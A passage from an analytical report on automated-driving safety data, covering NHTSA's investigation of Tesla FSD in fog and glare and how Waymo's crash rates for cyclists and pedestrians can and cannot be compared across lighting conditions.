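| Alleged defect | FSD fails to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility | The degradation detection system fails to notice impairment and warn the driver appropriately |
| When FSD must have been on | At some point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end | At some point from 15 seconds before the crash until its end |
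| How reduced visibility can be identified | Including detection by the car and consumers' allegations | Also including analysis after the crash |

Counts made under the two sets of definitions are not directly comparable. If FSD warned of fog in good time but still hit another car at full speed, that would fit the first description of the defect but perhaps not the second. A crash 20 seconds after the driver switched FSD off would count only under the 2024 definition, but the later definition explicitly includes crashes in which somebody identifies the poor visibility afterwards.

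### A request for results by condition

The July 2026 letter contains 24 numbered requests, several of which effectively require slice analysis. NHTSA asks for three measures of FSD's perception in four conditions.

| Condition | Maximum detection distance | Maximum classification distance | Accuracy of relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and well lit | Requested | Requested | Requested |
| Fog | Requested | Requested | Requested |
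| Smoke | Requested | Requested | Requested |
| Glare or direct sunlight | Requested | Requested | Requested |
| Airborne dust | No | No | No |
| Darkness | No | No | No |

Comparing fog with clear conditions would show how much distance the system loses in fog. Comparing detection with classification would show how long an object can be detected without being correctly classified, as Herzberg was in Tempe. NHTSA also asks for details such as fog density or visibility range, because "fog" can mean anything from a thin haze to a few metres of visibility.

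However, the request does not specify the type of object. In the Virginia tests on a rainy day, detectors found a car about three times as far away as a pedestrian. A single distance for fog could be the distance for a truck, which would not show how far away the system detects cyclists. A maximum can also be misleading, since a detector might find one car at 200 metres but detect cars reliably only within 60. If Tesla has no such measurements, it may supply comparable test data or, failing that, describe how it expects performance to change.

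For two versions of the degradation software, NHTSA also asks how many training and test examples show fog, glare or dust, which would show how much data covers each condition. It asks for counts of correct and incorrect results too, but does not explicitly ask Tesla to split them by condition. Without that split, good results on glare could hide poor ones on dust.

The mileage request has a similar gap. NHTSA asks for monthly distances by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather or lighting. Those figures could help estimate Teslas' crash rate per kilometre with FSD on, but not their rate in fog.

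### Crashes without condition labels

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period under investigation.

Missing labels can lower the apparent failure rate as well as the crash count. If Tesla relies partly on the car's own record of poor visibility to find these crashes, it is most likely to overlook those in which the car failed to recognize the conditions. Suppose 40 cars crash in fog, and the software recognizes the fog in 25 cases. Tesla finds all 25 in its records but only 5 of the other 15, through complaints or later analysis. The software then seems to have missed the fog in 5 of 30 crashes, or 17%, when it actually missed it in 15 of 40, or 38%.

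Labels from an independent source would reduce this bias. Investigators can use the time and location of a crash to look up weather-station data, as Kuznietsov and colleagues did for nuScenes, and to check whether the sun was low. They can also watch the video. NHTSA has asked for the time, coordinates and available video of each relevant crash, but Tesla must first identify which crashes are relevant. The agency has also asked about specific reports. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) concerns data on 22 incidents, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) concerns data on eight.

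Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla was judging its own software on crashes it already knew about, and the effect could have been an earlier warning rather than a prevented crash. NHTSA remains concerned about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

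### Photon counting, radar and Tesla's answers

According to NHTSA's summary closing the first stage of the investigation, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has asked how the technology works, which cars and software versions use it, and what the test results show. It has also asked whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash, and whether Tesla changed its warning thresholds because of it.

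The claim needs testing separately for each condition. If sunlight saturates part of the camera sensor, software cannot recover detail that the sensor never recorded. Fog and dust block and scatter light before it reaches the camera, so a remedy for glare might not help much with either.

NHTSA has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers concluded or whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

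Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon counting, the radar document and individual crashes. The detection distances and the error counts for the warning software were still due in August. These answers do not appear to be public.

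Tesla may have submitted FSD's detection distances in fog and glare confidentially, as it did with earlier answers in the investigation. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that competitors could use its answers to improve their own vehicles, and asked NHTSA to keep the marked material confidential permanently. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response had no public version. NHTSA may therefore already have the detection distances, but drivers and outside researchers cannot check them.

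## Crash records of driverless cars by lighting and road user

A driverless car relies on its software to brake because it has no human driver. Most of the public evidence on such cars comes from Waymo, whose taxis combine cameras, lidar and radar. The published records are not enough to tell whether these taxis hit more people after dark, as one might expect given that camera detectors miss more people at night than by day. The main reason is that nobody publishes how far the taxis drive in the dark.

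### From missed detections to crashes

A gap in detection does not necessarily lead to a gap in crashes. Lidar and radar work without street lighting, so they can detect a person the cameras miss. The car also gets many chances to detect a person as it approaches, although misses tend to persist from frame to frame.

Crash records also depend on where and how fast a car drives. On the dry-road assumptions used earlier, automatic braking stops a car within 15 metres from 25 mph (40 km/h), but needs about 32 metres from 40 mph. In the IIHS preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that 48% of Waymo's driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's taxis did not use freeways without a human driver in those years.

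A good crash record at night would not prove that the cameras work well in the dark, because the lidar may have detected what they missed, or other people may have got out of the way.

### Nine cyclist crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its taxis with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives the number of crashes with injuries, regardless of fault.

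| Crash with a | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | −94% to −74% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | −97% to −84% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% | −92% to −63% |

Waymo does not show intervals beside these figures. The intervals in the last column are based on the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. They do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the real uncertainty is larger.

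Waymo builds the benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage from the areas where the taxis operate, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
2. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense areas.
3. It raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that, according to a federal estimate, drivers never report to the police.
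4. It multiplies the resulting crash rate by the distance that the taxis covered.

The third step makes little difference to the conclusion. Without it, the benchmark would predict about 44 cyclist crashes instead of 65, and the nine that occurred would still be 80% fewer.

Time of day is a bigger problem, because crash rates are generally higher late at night, as Waymo acknowledges, and it cannot adjust for this with human mileage figures that are annual averages. If its taxis drive late at night more than people do, the benchmark for crashes in general is probably too low, which makes Waymo look worse than it should. For cyclist crashes the error could go the other way, because fewer people cycle at night and a fleet that drives late may meet fewer cyclists per mile than the average driver.

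Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published an earlier version of the comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injured cyclists and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo made both comparisons itself, but it releases its mileage and the ID numbers of the federal crash reports so that others can check the counts. It splits its results by city, severity and type of crash, but not by lighting.

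### A second count with a different benchmark

Teoh and colleagues did their own count of Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024, when its taxis drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Companies had to report even trivial contacts until NHTSA raised the threshold in June 2025, while human drivers often report nothing. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes, which put its crash rate 68% below that of human drivers.

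Only three of the 64 crashes involved a cyclist, and only one involved a pedestrian. The taxis' rate of cyclist crashes was 1.19 times the human rate, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 3.69. For pedestrians the ratio was 0.24, with an interval of 0.03 to 1.69. The taxis' true rate of cyclist crashes could therefore be much lower than that of human drivers, or more than three times as high.

Much of the contrast with Waymo's 86% reduction comes from differences in the human benchmarks. Over 50 million miles, the human crash rate that Teoh and colleagues used implies 2.5 cyclist crashes of any severity, while the human rate that Waymo used implies about 12 cyclist crashes with injuries. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for only a factor of 1.5 in this gap. Location probably explains most of the rest. San Francisco and its surroundings account for 32% of Waymo's miles in the IIHS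 study but only 12% of the human miles, and the human figure includes suburbs where the taxis did not operate. If cyclists are more common in central San Francisco, the pooled human rate is too low for a fair comparison.

Waymo's benchmark is probably the better comparison for cyclist crashes, because it reflects the streets where the taxis drive. A separate cyclist crash rate for the city of San Francisco would be a useful check.

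The IIHS study's analysis is independent, but its mileage data and crash descriptions come from Waymo. Two of its three authors had also worked with Waymo staff on a checklist of good practice for such comparisons.

### Crashes in the dark without miles in the dark

Teoh and colleagues, who count dawn and dusk as light, also report the lighting for the 64 crashes. Of these, 26 (41%) happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

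The difference may exist only because taxis often drive late at night. Calculating a crash rate for each lighting condition requires the number of miles driven in that condition, which Waymo does not publish. The table divides the same 64 crashes by three hypothetical shares of the 50 million miles.

| Share of miles in the dark | Crashes per million miles, dark | Crashes per million miles, light | Ratio |
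|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Teoh and colleagues warn that their percentages do not measure how likely a crash is in each condition, because the same percentages could arise whether darkness nearly triples the taxis' crash rate, leaves it unchanged or halves it.

No public source reports mileage separately for day and night. Waymo releases its miles by city and by small squares on the map, and federal statistics give human mileage by year, urban area and type of road. NHTSA's reporting order requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and most of Waymo's competitors publish little or nothing. For industry-wide mileage, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had to use a trade association's running totals, such as 145 million miles by May 2025. Teoh and colleagues want companies to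 report mileage by month, by location and by whether a person supervises the car, but that would still not separate night from day.

The small number of crashes also limits what the records can show about cyclists at night. Suppose 30% of Waymo's 271 million miles were driven in the dark, and three of the nine cyclist crashes happened then. The cyclist crash rate in the dark could then be anywhere from a third of the rate in the light to four times that rate.

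Miles are also an imperfect measure of exposure to cyclists. If taxis injure one cyclist per 30 million miles both by day and at night, but meet half as many cyclists per mile at night, each cyclist they meet at night runs twice the risk. Waymo could count these encounters from its sensor records, but the count would leave out any cyclist the sensors never detected, so somebody would have to check a sample of the recordings independently.

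An engineer looking for a perception problem needs to compare a driverless car's crash rate at night with its own rate by day, rather than with the rate of human drivers at night. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles by day and four at night, while a driverless car has 0.2 and 0.8. The car's crash rate is 90% lower than the human rate by day and 80% lower at night, yet it quadruples after dark.

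### The dawn and dusk result

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024, *Nature Communications*) seems to avoid the need for mileage data by comparing crashes only with other crashes. The study matched each of 548 automated-vehicle crashes in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles, 2,740 in all, on the same type of road and at the same place or a similar one within five miles. It also controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. A statistical model then estimated which features distinguished the automated vehicle's crash from its five matches. The odds ratio for dawn or dusk was 5.25 (95% interval 2.55 to 10.79).

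To simplify, suppose each automated-car crash is matched with one human-driver crash. If only the automated car crashed at dusk in 10 of 100 pairs, and only the human driver did in 2, the odds ratio is 10/2, or 5. The other 88 pairs, in which both crashes happened in the same sort of light, do not affect it. Because the researchers had already matched on time of day, the light was probably the same in most of their matched sets too, so the estimate must rest on far fewer than 548 crashes. In their full data, 3.5% of crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles happened at dawn or dusk, a share that would be about 19 of the 548.

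That 3.5% is lower than the 4.9% for human-driven vehicles, which would give an odds ratio of about 0.7 without matching. The two samples differ, so matching can legitimately reverse the raw comparison, but a change from 0.7 to 5.25 needs an explanation. The model also adjusts for crash type and injury severity, which may partly explain the change. Both are results of a crash, and adjusting for results can distort the estimated effect of a condition that existed before it.

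The paper's abstract describes automated vehicles' crashes as 5.25 times more frequent at dawn or dusk. The odds ratio does not measure crash frequency, because the data contain no trips without a crash. If automated cars crashed as often per mile as human drivers in every kind of light, but did 15% of their driving at dawn and dusk while humans did 5%, the unmatched odds ratio would be 3.4. Matching on time of day removes part of this effect, but 5:30 p.m. is dark in December and bright in June, so a difference could remain if the fleet drove more in some months than in others.

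Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, points out that Abdel-Aty and Ding's data mix automated driving with driver assistance. The matched model used only vehicles built for automated driving, but the automation was not necessarily always on. In the wider data, a person was driving such a vehicle in 72% of the rear-end crashes in which it ran into a human-driven one.

Reporting also differs between the two groups. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report property damage of any amount, while the human crashes come from police records. The additional reports of minor crashes would change the odds ratio only if they were spread unevenly over the day, for example if minor contacts were especially common at dusk or human drivers were especially likely not to report them then. Jang tried to address this by repeating each comparison under several definitions of a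 reportable crash. Two differences, neither related to lighting, held up under every definition: driverless cars had smaller shares of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path.

Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that sensors may adapt too slowly to changing light, or that shadows and reflections may interfere with them. Low sun can impair a camera, but the study has no sensor records to test either explanation.

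### What a collision report reveals

In May 2025, a Waymo taxi stopped at a stop sign in Los Angeles at 8 p.m., shortly after sunset. Plants blocked part of its view to the left. The taxi then collided with a cyclist, who suffered a minor injury. The recorded speed was 3 mph. These details come from the company's partly redacted report to NHTSA, as reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025).

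At 2:56 p.m. one day in September 2025, another Waymo travelling at 19 mph in Atlanta collided with a cyclist who rode out from a trail that crosses the road. According to the federal report, which Platform Aeronaut also reproduced, the collision caused a minor injury that required hospital treatment.

Neither the collision at dusk nor the one in daylight shows that the software failed to detect anybody. In Los Angeles, the plants may have hidden the cyclist from every sensor until it was too late, in which case the question is whether the car edged forward carefully enough. In Atlanta, the software may have detected the cyclist late, detected them early but predicted that they would stop, or braked as soon as anyone could have expected.

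The standard fields are not enough to tell these explanations apart. A June 2026 report of another cyclist collision, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), gives the time, weather, road type and car's movement, and states whether the car was within its operational design domain. Investigators looking into a perception failure would also need to know when each sensor first detected the cyclist, what class and path the software assigned to the cyclist, and when it issued the command to brake. The NTSB had such a record for the crash in Tempe.

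Some cyclist collisions have little to do with detecting people ahead. In San Francisco in March 2026, a passenger opened the rear door of a stationary Waymo as a cyclist approached in the bicycle lane, according to Platform Aeronaut's copy of the crash report. A July 2024 report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles describes a cyclist who reached out and touched a stationary Waymo, then fell. Waymo filed the report although it was unclear whether any impact had occurred.

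The descriptions also reflect the perspective of the companies that wrote them. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the coded contact points showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model gave that answer in only 7 of them. The model had been told to use only the contact points, and Jang concludes that the operator's framing influenced its answers.

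Outside evidence helps, but it may still reveal little about perception. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports a preliminary account from Dallas police of a death at about 11:30 p.m. in August 2026. An SUV hit a man who had entered the road, and he fell into the next lane, where a Waymo hit him. Waymo told CBS News that its car had detected him in advance and slowed to about 5 mph. This would be direct evidence of detection at night, but only Waymo has described the sensor data.

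The NTSB is investigating a daytime collision between a Waymo taxi and a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the preliminary findings, which draw on video from the taxi and a school camera. The child got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle in front. The taxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries. The queue could have hidden her, but it is not clear from the findings how long the taxi's sensors had a clear view of her before it braked.
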